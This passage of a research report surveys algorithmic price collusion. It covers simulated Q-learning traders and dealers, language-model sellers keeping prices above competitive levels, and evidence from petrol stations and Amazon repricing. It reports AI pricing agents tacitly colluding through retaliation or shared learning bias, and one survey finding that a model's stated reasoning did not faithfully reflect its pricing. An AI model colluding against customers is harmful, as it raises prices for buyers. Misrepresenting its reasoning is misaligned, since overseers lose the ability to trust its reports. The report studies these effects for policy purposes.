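The simulations of Calvano and colleagues suggest that retaliation explains high prices better than a lack of exploration does, since three sellers with memory earned more when they had longer to explore and a lower learning rate. The two-price market suggests why their sellers without memory priced competitively after random exploration but not when their tables started with unrealistically high values. Against a rival who chooses at random, $0.50 earns 0.94 on average and $2 earns 0.50, so two sellers who have explored heavily both prefer the low price when exploration ends. Its estimate then falls to 0.625, but this is still above the estimate for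 $2, so they have no reason to switch. If instead both estimates start at 2 and the sellers always try the same price at the same time, both estimates fall until the one for $0.50 drops below 1. The sellers then stay at $2 because its estimate never falls below 1.

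## Learning dealers and speculators in simulated financial markets

Traders can also raise their profits without misleading anyone, by competing less with each other. In most of the pricing simulations, a seller's profit depended only on the sellers' prices, but a trader's profit also depends on strangers' orders, which arrive at random. This randomness makes it harder for a trader to tell what a rival did and what its own last action was worth.

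### Speculators who know the value

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a market in which two Q-learning speculators trade a new asset in every round. The asset pays out its value at the end of the round, much like an option about to expire. The speculators know this value in advance, and nobody else does. They trade alongside three other participants:

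- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts, for reasons unrelated to the value.
- Uninformed investors ignore news. They buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sees the speculators' and noise traders' orders only as a single total, and sets one price for everybody. It tries to keep its own holdings small and the price close to the value.

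In the main version there are many uninformed investors, and the price is then very close to

price = average value + (speculators' orders + noise traders' orders) / 500.

A speculator who buys earns the value minus the price on each share, but its buying raises the price for both speculators. Suppose the average value is $1, this round's asset is worth $2, and the noise traders stay away:

| A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
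|---|---|---|---|---|
| 166.7 | 166.7 | $1.67 | $56 | $56 |
| 125 | 125 | $1.50 | $63 | $63 |
| 170 | 125 | $1.59 | $70 | $51 |

The top row shows the competitive outcome, and the middle row shows what a cartel would choose, with speculators trading less on what they know. The bottom row shows the incentive to deviate from the cartel, with A placing roughly the largest order the simulation allowed. Dou and colleagues use the same profit index as the pricing studies, but even a perfect cartel earns only 12.5 per cent more than competing speculators, so a high index corresponds to a small gain in money.

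Each speculator chooses among 15 order sizes based on the last price, the last value and the current value. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session only when both policies had stayed the same for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round a second, day and night, that is between eight months and nearly 1,600 years. In response to concerns about training time, Dou and colleagues say that trading firms commonly train such software in simulated markets first.

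### Retaliation in a quiet market

When the noise traders' orders had a standard deviation of 0.1 shares, the profit index averaged about 0.75, which corresponds to profits roughly 10 per cent above the competitive level. Noise of this size typically moves the price by a fiftieth of a cent, whereas the price rises by 9 cents if a rival buys 170 shares instead of 125. A speculator that knows the last value and the last price can therefore detect such an increase without seeing the rival's order.

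The speculators learned something close to the scheme of Green and Porter, in which an unusual price sets off a temporary price war. After the training, the researchers added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the speculators. When this order was 0.25 per cent of a speculator's usual order, they did not respond on average. When it was 2.5, 11.5 or 15 per cent, both traded more aggressively in the next round, although neither had cheated. The increase was about the same for all three sizes, and a slight increase remained in the round after.

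Dou and colleagues also forced one speculator to trade more for a single round. That speculator gained and its rival lost, but in the next round both traded aggressively and lost. When they removed the last price from the speculators' state, the index fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the profits depended on responses to past prices, and it matches what happened to Calvano and colleagues' sellers without memory.

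It is less certain that the threat would deter a cleverer rival. Numerical tests by Dou and colleagues suggest that no local deviation would be profitable. This seems narrower than calculating the best possible plan against a partner whose strategy is fixed, a test that most of the Q-learning sellers failed. Dou and colleagues say that the learned strategies fall short of a full equilibrium, in which each speculator would respond optimally in every situation.

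### What noise does to a threat

If the standard deviation of the noise rises to 100 shares, noise alone typically moves the price by 20 cents, which obscures the 9 cents that a greedy rival adds.

Noise also makes retaliation hard to learn. With fixed demand, a Q-learning seller can link a price cut to the low-value state that follows it, but in a noisy market, restrained and aggressive orders lead to nearly the same mixture of next states. The last term of the Q-learning formula, which values the next state, is then about the same for both, so the learner can distinguish them only by their immediate profit. The sellers in Calzolari and colleagues' simulations still learned to punish, but the main experiment had only two levels of demand.

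Dou and colleagues prove that strategies triggered by prices cannot support collusion when noise is heavy, or at any level of noise when there are few uninformed investors. In the second case, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives, so speculators must trade cautiously to avoid revealing their information, and noise again dominates the price.

The simulation results matched the proofs. With many uninformed investors, the speculators relied mainly on retaliation when the standard deviation of the noise was below about 3 shares, and hardly used it above about 20. When the standard deviation was 100 shares, a speculator did not react if its rival suddenly traded more, even though the speculator lost money in that round. Yet profits stayed well above the competitive level. As noise increased, the profit index fell at first and then rose again.

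### A bias against large orders

The second rise comes from a learning error. In the example above, suppose noise traders happen to buy 100 shares. The price rises 20 cents, which costs a speculator $25 on an order of 125 shares and $34 on an order of 170. That $9 difference is more than the larger order's true advantage against a rival who holds back, which is about $7.

After some bad luck, the estimate for the larger order drops below the estimate for the smaller one. The speculator then stops placing large orders, so the estimate stays too low. The effect of good luck doesn't last, because the speculator keeps placing the large order until ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Large orders are more exposed to noise, so this asymmetry affects them most. The speculators profit from the resulting bias because they all share it. Dou and colleagues call it over-pruning, and nickname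 the result "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the price-triggered threats. Random shocks alone can start this bias, unlike the correlated errors of sellers who react to each other's price changes.

The effect of the discount factor is further evidence that the two causes differ. More patient speculators earned higher profits in the quiet market, as one would expect if threats about the future mattered, but patience made almost no difference in the noisy market.

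This report counts only retaliation as tacit collusion. Dou and colleagues use "collusion" for both retaliation and the bias, but accept that the bias may not qualify under Calvano and colleagues' terminology. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word altogether because collusion requires a secret agreement and these speculators have none. The objection to the label is fair, but other traders lose money in either case.

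### Who pays, and what happens to prices

The table shows average results per round in three of the simulated markets, in the model's own units.

| Uninformed investors | Noise (standard deviation) | What the speculators learned | Speculators' combined profit | Who lost it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 0.1 | Retaliation | 108 | Uninformed investors |
| Many | 100 | Bias | 108 | Uninformed investors 88, noise traders 20 |
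| Few | 2 | Bias | 1.08 | Noise traders |

Most of these losses would occur without collusion, because only the speculators know the value. By the model's formulas, competing speculators would have taken about 98 from the uninformed investors in the first market, so the speculators' restraint added roughly 10 to those investors' losses.

Collusion increases the pricing error proportionally more than it increases profits. In the example, an index of 0.75 corresponds to orders of about 146 shares each, halfway between the competitive and cartel order sizes. The price is then $1.58, which misses the true value by 42 cents, compared with 33 cents under competition. Profits are about a tenth higher than under competition, and the pricing error is about a quarter higher. Dou and colleagues find that more collusion, by either route, makes prices less accurate and less informative. It also reduces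 liquidity, which they measure by how large a noise order must be to change the market maker's holdings by a given amount.

Adding speculators generally reduced the profit index and improved all three measures. Limiting the software's memory is a riskier remedy. It might prevent retaliation, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could worsen the bias. The bias also complicates market design. As *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out, markets can work well with naive traders if the traders' errors are independent, but learning agents may make the same errors.

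### Dealers with better-informed clients

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) simulated a market in which the dealers use learning software to set prices and their clients know what the share is worth. In each round, a client asks two Q-learning dealers for a price at which to buy one share. The share is worth $4 or $0 with equal probability, and the dealers find out which only afterwards. The client will pay up to the share's value plus a random personal amount, which has a standard deviation of $5 and may be negative. The dealer with the lower price makes the sale, or the two split it if their prices match.

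A dealer who charged $2, the share's average value, would lose money because clients buy more often when the share is worth $4. This problem is called adverse selection. The competitive price, at which dealers break even, is $2.68. The dealers could choose prices from $1.10 to $14.90 in 10-cent steps, and the highest one-round equilibrium price with those steps is $2.80.

After a million clients, the dealers charged $4.97 on average, and more than the competitive price in all 1,000 runs. Their markup over the average value was $2.97, compared with $0.68 under competition. They had no memory of past prices, so they could not have been punishing each other.

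Prices fell at first as the dealers learned to undercut each other, but they mostly stopped falling after about 20,000 clients. With both dealers at $5, each earns 30 cents per client on average, and a dealer who cut to $4.90 would earn 59 cents. But about 70 per cent of clients buy from nobody at $4.90, so most trials of the lower price earn nothing. The rest earn either 90 cents or $4.90. By the model's formulas, the standard deviation of profit at the lower price is about $1.34, more than twice the average. (Colliard and colleagues give $1.71, which fits their version without adverse selection.) The dealers experiment less over time, and they stop before they have learned that the lower price is better.

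Markups rose when profits were noisier, as expected if noise is the cause. When clients' personal amounts varied more, the competitive markup fell but the learned markup rose. Adverse selection, by contrast, raised the dealers' quotes but lowered their profit per trade, because it made large gains rarer and profits less variable. The dealers learned to protect themselves from better-informed clients more successfully than they learned to compete.

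A rival's experiments also make it harder for a dealer to learn. When the researchers fixed one dealer's price at $5, the other learned to charge $4.90 after about 46,000 clients on average. More exploration also made prices more competitive, although HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), a summary of the study, suggests that dealers might need billions of trades. Firms may not want to explore that much, because experiments cost money and a firm that learns to undercut eventually teaches its rival to do the same. In an extension where the firms chose their own learning settings, they kept exploration fairly low.

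The dealers also responded to increases in risk but not to decreases. When the researchers temporarily widened the gap between the share's two possible values from $4 to $7, the average markup rose from about $3 to nearly $4 within a few hundred clients. When they narrowed the gap to $1, prices did not move. The dealers switch prices when falling profits make the current price look worse than an alternative, so the higher profits from a narrower gap gave them no reason to change.

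Markups shrank gradually as the number of dealers rose towards ten, although in standard theory two are enough for full competition. Colliard and colleagues note that spreads on Canadian stocks also narrowed gradually as high-frequency market makers entered. The similarity is suggestive but does not show that those firms used learning software or made these errors.

Learning dealers can also compete hard if their designers set them against each other. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), one agent trained in a zero-sum setting, where its gain was its rival's loss, took much of the rival's business and narrowed the average spread.

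### The minimum price step

Regulators can influence this competition by changing the tick, the minimum price step. Suppose two dealers share an order for 100 units that cost them $10.00 each. With a one-cent tick, neither gains by undercutting a price of $10.02, since selling 100 units at a one-cent profit earns the same as selling 50 at two cents. With a five-cent tick, the same is true at $10.10. A larger tick therefore lets dealers keep a larger markup without any threat of retaliation.

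In *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022) used differential equations to model learning algorithms and study the effects of tick size. They proved that many of these algorithms settle on equilibria of the one-round game in symmetric two-player games. In their market-making model, a large tick size hindered competition, while a smaller one reduced clients' trading costs but slowed learning. They call the dealers' profits tacit collusion. If those profits come from one-round equilibria, dealers don't need to retaliate to protect them, so the paper uses the term more broadly than this report does.

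Colliard and colleagues found that slow learning can cancel the benefit of a smaller tick. When they cut the tick from $1.00 to $0.10 and left exploration unchanged, the average markup rose because the dealers had to spread the same number of experiments over ten times as many prices. Cutting the tick further lowered the markup slightly. When they increased exploration so that the dealers tried each price equally often, smaller ticks did reduce markups. The two studies are compatible, since a smaller tick helps only if the software has time to explore the additional prices. US regulators have cut the tick from a penny to half a cent for some stocks, so it matters whether firms retrain their algorithms after such a change.

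### Real orders and replaced algorithms

None of the three studies tested a learning algorithm in a real market. Dou and colleagues drew the noise in each round independently of earlier rounds, and Colliard and colleagues drew their clients the same way. Real orders often come in runs and respond to earlier prices, which could make a rival's behaviour easier or harder to detect. The speculators also knew each asset's value exactly, and neither they nor the dealers carried unsold holdings from one round to the next.

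The studies also leave out firms that retrain or replace their algorithms while others keep trading. This could matter most for the speculators' learning bias. In the noisy market, a firm could switch to larger orders without retaliation. A rough calculation from the example suggests that it could detect the $7 advantage by trying each order size a few hundred times in the same situation and comparing average profits. A firm that audited its own software might therefore end this kind of restraint quickly, at least until its rival adapted. In the quiet market, the same experiment would set off a price war and might persuade the firm to keep its software unchanged.

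## Markets with human sellers and language-model sellers

Most of the sellers, dealers and speculators in the preceding experiments were Q-learning programs that had trained against copies of themselves. A firm that uses such a program may instead face a person or a seller run by a language model, which is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. Experiments with both kinds of rival help show which results depend on Q-learning.

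### People and Q-learning sellers in one market

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Tobias Werner of the University of Southampton used a market simple enough for people to learn quickly. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is 4 or less. Sellers who tie for the lowest price share the customers equally. Production is free and prices are whole numbers from 0 to 5, so the monopoly price is 4. Werner takes 1 as the competitive price, although 0 is also a one-round equilibrium, and 2 is one too when there are only two sellers.

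He recruited 313 people for five kinds of market. They played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new partners in each game, and were paid according to their profits. In the mixed markets, they knew which sellers were algorithms but not how the algorithms worked. Some participants made no decisions and collected an algorithm's profits, so a person who undercut an algorithm still took money from another participant.

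| Sellers | Average price, all games |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

People improved with practice. Pairs averaged 2.14 in their first game and 2.84 in their third, still far below the 3.97 of two algorithms. Groups of three rose from 1.57 to 2.40, matching three algorithms. In this market, algorithms colluded more than people when there were two sellers, but when there were three, they colluded more only than inexperienced people.

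The algorithms had far more preparation than the people, who played 53 rounds in total. Werner chose the algorithms' learning settings from 10,000 combinations, using a score that rewarded high profits in every state and penalised policies that fell short of the best response. With the settings he selected for two sellers, an algorithm still picks its price at random 37 per cent of the time after 100 million rounds. He reports similar comparisons for other settings. With three sellers, however, 53 per cent of algorithms across the whole range of settings learned to always charge the competitive price, compared with 1 per cent at the selected settings.

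In the mixed markets, the algorithm followed a frozen policy that was essentially win-stay, lose-shift. If any seller departed from 4, it charged 1 until every seller charged 1, then returned to 4. A person who works this out can either cooperate by charging 4 every round or exploit the algorithm by charging 3 when it is about to charge 4 and 1 when it is about to charge 1. Against one algorithm, cooperation earns 120 per round, while exploitation alternates between 180 and 30, averaging 105. Against two algorithms, cooperation earns only 80 per round and exploitation averages 100.

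Werner estimates that in the last game, 61 per cent of people cooperated with a single algorithm, 29 per cent exploited it and 10 per cent always charged 1. With two algorithms, 48 per cent still cooperated, although exploiting them was more profitable. Prices were lowest when two people faced one algorithm. After any disagreement, both people had to charge 1 in the same round and then both return to 4, and most groups failed to coordinate this.

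Prices rose only when both sellers used the algorithm. A firm with one human rival would not have raised prices by adopting it, since the difference between 2.61 and 2.48 is not statistically significant.

Werner's results also partly answer the objection that Q-learning sellers fail to cooperate with sellers they did not train with. The 100 best-scoring two-seller algorithms had all learned the same rule, so any two of them should cooperate even if they come from different training runs. A firm that screened its candidates for weaknesses would probably choose one of these. Screening worked less well with three sellers. Only 26 per cent of the best 100 learned that rule, and 53 per cent used longer punishments, most of them unique to a single training run.

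### Sellers that need no training in the market

Language models avoid the long learning phase because their developers train them before they enter a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. In every round, each copy received a prompt telling it to maximise long-run profit. The prompt also contained its unit cost, a limit on what customers would pay, and up to 100 rounds of its own results and both sellers' prices. GPT-4 keeps no memory between rounds, so the researchers had it write down plans and insights, which they included in its next prompt. They did not provide the demand formula, suggest cooperation or mention that the rival was a program.

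Each run lasted 300 rounds, or about a day at five minutes a round, compared with roughly eight years for the Q-learning sellers. The researchers ran two versions of the prompt 21 times each, and both produced prices above the competitive level over the last 50 rounds. One version produced an average price of 1.69, or 0.48 on the price index. The other produced higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and near-monopoly profits.

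In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the prompt that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, which gives a price index of 0.70, but the profit index was only 0.43. If every seller had charged 1.79, the profit index would have been nearly 0.9, so prices must have varied a lot between runs or sellers.

Even a small model can collude to keep prices high. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 colluded tacitly over 300 rounds, even though the researchers had led it to expect prices near the competitive level.

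These experiments largely answer the objection about slow learning, but they provide less evidence about what an agent learns from profit alone. A Q-learning seller starts with no knowledge of markets, while a language model's training text probably includes economics textbooks and, as Fish and colleagues note, may include papers on algorithmic collusion. The language model's high prices could come from that text as well as from experience in the market.

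Fish and colleagues had no human sellers for comparison. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) compares language models with people in a different setting, the double auction, where both buyers and sellers post offers. Markets of language models did not get as close to the competitive outcome as markets of people did, and collusion is only one possible reason.

### Instructions and information

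Fish and colleagues used two prompts that differ by only a few lines. The one that led to higher prices told the seller to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. When given the first prompt and asked whether a lower price would sell more, the model still answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the wording seems to have changed which considerations it acted on.

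Making Q-learning sellers less patient lowered prices. Fish and colleagues added a statement to the second prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, but the average price stayed at 1.69. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the time horizon in the seller's goal and found a large effect. Two patient sellers based on DeepSeek-R1 charged about 22 per cent more than the competitive price, a patient seller and a short-sighted one charged about 10 per cent more, and two short-sighted sellers charged almost exactly the competitive price. The results are compatible, because even a very patient seller prefers earlier profit to later profit.

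The information a seller receives matters too. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a language model. In one, the model received the full history of both sellers' prices and set a price every round. In the other, it received only a summary of its own results and, every 50 rounds, set the probability of charging each of 21 prices.

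In the market with differentiated products, sellers of the first kind charged about the monopoly price, while sellers of the second kind had a price index of 0.13. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index, as did summarising the history. Having the model set probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Each version was run only five times and the results varied widely, so the effect sizes are uncertain. But a regulator who read only the prompts would miss much of what determines the price.

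However, hiding rivals' prices does not reliably keep prices competitive. Bichler and colleagues paired a seller that saw all prices with one that saw only its own results. The first kept returning to high prices, and the second learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. Prices stayed well above the competitive level, although this was a single run.

### Different models in the same market

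Critics of the Q-learning results point out that the simulated sellers all use the same program with the same settings. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested the cheapest language models from four developers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model), with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds in a larger version of the same market, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, and the table gives averages over the last 50 rounds.

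| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Profit index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
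| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The GPT-only markets show why a low profit index can be misleading. Most of these sellers let their prices drift far above the monopoly price and lost customers, so buyers and sellers both did badly. In four of the Gemini-only runs, all sellers kept their opening price of 3.00 and each earned less than half the competitive profit.

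Using different models did not reliably lower prices. Gemini and Claude earned more together than either did in a market of its own, while the market with one of each model was close to competitive on average. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, none of these effects was statistically significant on his main test, though the result for one of each model passed a second test.

Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and Claude always opened at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds before Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing theirs. Markets with Gemini sellers tended to settle at higher prices, but Gemini's rivals often benefited more than Gemini did. In the markets shared with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and had a profit index of 0.59, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had an index of 0.87.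 DeepSeek also earned more than Claude, which earned more than Gemini, and GPT earned least against every partner. When the market had one seller of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

A regulator looking for the seller that profited most from high prices could therefore pick one that had only followed. The ranking may not last, since it comes from one prompt and four inexpensive models.

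Keppo and colleagues also found that a larger and a smaller version of their model together charged 21 per cent more than the competitive price, about the same as two large ones, with the larger model leading. The number of sellers mattered more than whether they were identical. Prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Lee's four Claude sellers kept prices much higher, so the number of sellers needed for competition may depend on the model.

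### Price wars in the sellers' notes and in their prices

To find out why GPT-4 kept prices high, Fish and colleagues split the sellers' written plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The prompt that led to higher prices also produced more of these sentences.

The researchers also tested whether a model's written plans affect its prices. They returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced the seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. When they instead inserted sentences about undercutting the competitor, prices fell by 0.038. The researchers erased the insights in both cases, so the opposite effects must come largely from the sentences. This is good evidence that such text affects prices,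 but 0.039 is only about 9 per cent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

The evidence that sellers retaliate is weaker. When a rival's price had been 10 cents lower, a seller with the prompt that led to higher prices charged about 1 cent less in the next round. With the other prompt, the difference was about a fifth of a cent. If both sellers charge 1.78 and one cuts to 1.62 for a single round, the demand formula implies that the larger response would cost the seller that cut its price only about half of what it had gained. However, Fish and colleagues estimated these responses from ordinary price movements, and a large forced cut might provoke a stronger one.

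Lee's sellers were also slow to retaliate once prices had settled. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them by at least a cent, Gemini sellers lowered their prices in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 per cent. A seller that cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 would raise its profit for the round from 0.20 to 0.34 if the other three kept their prices unchanged. These sellers may therefore have been passing up profitable price cuts, which Calvano and colleagues would call spurious collusion. Their plans contained warnings of price wars that rivals would seldom have started, which may be why they didn't cut prices.

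Language-model sellers' own explanations do not reliably show how they set prices. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which the most collusive model openly stated that it meant to cooperate, but its written reasoning did not faithfully reflect how it chose prices. The model with the most faithful reasoning still charged more than the competitive price.

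The best-plan calculation, a test that most Q-learning sellers failed, would be more informative. Bichler and colleagues describe an equivalent test for language models but leave it to future work, so it is not yet known whether threats would deter a well-informed rival.

### Newcomers and other kinds of software

Language-model sellers start each run without having been trained with a particular partner. Gemini and Claude still earned high profits together, which shows that they can reach high prices without such training. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* also mentions program-optimised prompts that produced stable collusion near the monopoly price and continued to do so in new markets.

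A new seller might still disrupt a market where prices are already high. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports a pilot study of how collusion persists, using GPT-6-Luna and the prompts of Fish and colleagues. The pilot could not test this because new sellers did not charge competitive prices to begin with. If prices stay high after a seller is replaced, the two sellers may be cooperating, or the new one may charge high prices in any market. In either case, replacing the seller with a fresh copy would do little for customers.

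Pairing a language-model seller with a different kind of program might limit collusion. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language model with a Q-learning seller, prices were 2 per cent above the competitive level if the Q-learning policy was frozen and 8 per cent above it if the policy kept learning. The pairs did not reach sustained collusion within 1,000 rounds.

But firms may not keep the slower software. In Bichler and colleagues' market with identical products, a language model that saw only summaries earned 71 to 72 per cent of the combined profit over 2,000 rounds against four standard learning methods. It did so mainly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. This gives a firm a reason to switch to a language model, and if its rivals switch too, the market loses the variety that had helped to keep prices down.

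The advantage largely disappeared against methods that also learn from the prices they did not charge. One such method kept its price just below the high prices of a language model that had access to the full price history, and took 71 per cent of the combined profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds the language model stopped charging its high price, and both sellers' prices fell to about half the maximum.

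## Deployed pricing software, enforcement cases and the law

Petrol stations, online shops and landlords already use software to set prices. In the experiments described so far, researchers knew how each agent worked and could rerun it under different conditions. Researchers who study real markets usually see only the prices, so they have to infer which companies use software and what it does.

### German petrol stations

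*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies German petrol stations from 2016 to 2018. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to the authorities in real time. Regulators introduced the rule because they worried about tacit collusion and wanted drivers to find cheap petrol. The rule also gives pricing software a complete record of rivals' prices.

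Suppliers began to sell such software widely in Germany in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They tracked the number of daily price changes, the speed of responses to rivals, and the responses to oil prices and local weather, as Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each measure, they found the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If two of these changes came within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. Some stations may have qualified by chance, but most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software is thought to have arrived.

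Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect their prices. For instance, a manager who expects a nearby rival to close might buy software and raise prices for reasons unrelated to it. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a decision at headquarters should not depend on one station's circumstances. This method would mislead them if a brand introduced software and a new pricing policy at the same time. In a draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) checked the results by using the quality of local broadband instead, and found similar but somewhat larger effects.

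The margin is the gap between the retail and wholesale price. The table compares the draft with the journal version, as described by Clark, Ershov and Friberg (2024) in *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader*, a report for the Swedish competition authority.

| | 2021 draft | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Stations counted as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
| Average rise in an adopter's margin | About 9% | About 15% |
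| Rise if only some stations in a small market adopt | None (one of two stations) | None (one of two, or one or two of three) |
| Rise if every station in a small market adopts | 38% (two stations) | 36% (two or three stations) |

The researchers changed the signs they used to identify adoption between the two versions, which affected the first two rows much more than the last two. The 36 per cent rise amounts to 3.1 cents a litre, or about €1.55 on a 50-litre tank. The researchers' own summaries of the rise range from 30 per cent, in a 2024 webinar for MSI, to almost 40 per cent. The figure applies to at most the fifth of the country's stations that adopted, and probably to far fewer.

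Stations without local competitors did not raise their margins after adopting the pricing software. If the software had mainly helped stations predict demand, these stations should have gained too, so the researchers conclude that it weakened competition. This comparison rests on few stations. According to Friberg, only 526 of the 14,565 stations had no local competitor, and if a fifth of those adopted the software, the estimate comes from about 105.

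The draft also found that once both stations in a two-station market had adopted pricing software, each was more likely to match a price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Instant matching can be enough to deter price cuts. In the $4-to-$6 market, a cut from $6 to $4.50 is profitable only until the rival matches it. Assad and colleagues had identified adopters partly by their fast responses, so they were likely to find faster responses of some kind, but nothing in that method made this more likely for cuts than for rises.

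In the draft, margins began to increase about a year after both stations had adopted the software. In the journal version, according to Friberg, the increase was gradual and took more than a year to reach its full size. Assad and colleagues suggest that the software was learning not to compete, and Frick also reads the delay as a learning curve. The delay is the study's best evidence that something was learned, but it does not show that the software did the learning. Station owners may have taken a year to notice that price cuts no longer brought in customers, or software suppliers may have adjusted the stations' settings.

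### Swedish stations with known software

Friberg had data that the German study lacked, because a Swedish government inquiry into fuel prices required companies to disclose which software each station used and when they switched it on. Between January 2021 and August 2023, three of the four largest chains used pricing algorithms, almost all of them rule-based, meaning a programmer had written the instructions. Only a few stations, all in one chain, used software that learned.

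The stations with learning software changed their prices much more often and by smaller amounts. Their margins were slightly lower than those of comparable stations, although Friberg (2025) adds in *Pricing Algorithms* that they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand. This is consistent with the German result, where a lone adopter did not raise margins either. A handful of stations in one chain cannot show what happens when competing stations all use learning software.

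The rule-based stations may be more informative about Germany. In Swedish markets with two stations, stations with rule-based software responded to price cuts faster than stations where people set the price. The German researchers found similar behaviour and attributed it to learning, but an ordinary rule can produce it. Friberg points out that most of the German software may well have been rule-based too.

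### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

Many independent sellers on Amazon use repricing software, which changes their prices automatically when a competitor's price changes. Sellers typically choose how far to undercut competitors and set a minimum price. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* compared prices before and after sellers adopted such tools. The sellers' own prices fell by 17 per cent on average and market prices by nearly 10 per cent, so the software at first made these markets more competitive.

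Repricing companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. For example, two sellers of the same shoe might keep undercutting each other by a cent until the price reaches $20. One has a resetting rule and jumps to $30. The other's software is still set to price a cent below its rival, so it goes up to $29.99, and the undercutting starts again. This is less likely to work with more sellers, because if any of them stays near $20, the software can undercut that price instead.

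Musolff found that when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by an average of 11.4 per cent. Combined with the average fall of 9.7 per cent, this rise would leave prices almost exactly where they started (0.903 × 1.114 = 1.006), although the two estimates come from different comparisons. In Musolff's model, the average price over a cycle would equal the monopoly price if resetting spread, but resetting was still rare in the data.

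These cycles resemble the ones that Klein's Q-learning sellers produced with 25 permitted prices. Klein's sellers found theirs through trial and error, whereas the companies that sell resetting rules designed those rules to raise prices. Someone could not tell the two apart from the price charts alone.

### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

Prices can also rise simply because one company reacts faster than another. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two of the retailers could change a price within an hour, one changed prices daily, and two changed them early on Sunday mornings. The fastest retailers quickly responded to the slower ones. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30 per cent more.

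The $4-to-$6 market shows why a difference in speed can matter. Suppose A can change its price only once a week, while B can respond within an hour and always chooses the price that earns it most. If A raises its price, B will soon raise its own a little, so A loses fewer customers than it would if B stood still. A therefore does best to choose a price above $4:

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
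|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | $4.00 | $4.00 | $32.00 | $32.00 |
| A sets its price first and B responds | $4.29 | $4.07 | $32.14 | $33.15 |

Both sellers earn more, and the faster one has the lower price and the higher profit, as in Brown and MacKay's general result. B responds in its own immediate interest, not to punish A, and A takes that response into account.

In the 2021 version of the paper, Brown and MacKay fitted a model of this kind to the five retailers and estimated that average prices were 5 per cent higher, and profits 10 per cent higher, than if all the retailers had set prices at the same time. These estimates depend on the model. The price gaps were observed in the data, but retailers that change prices weekly may also charge more because of their delivery terms or their customers.

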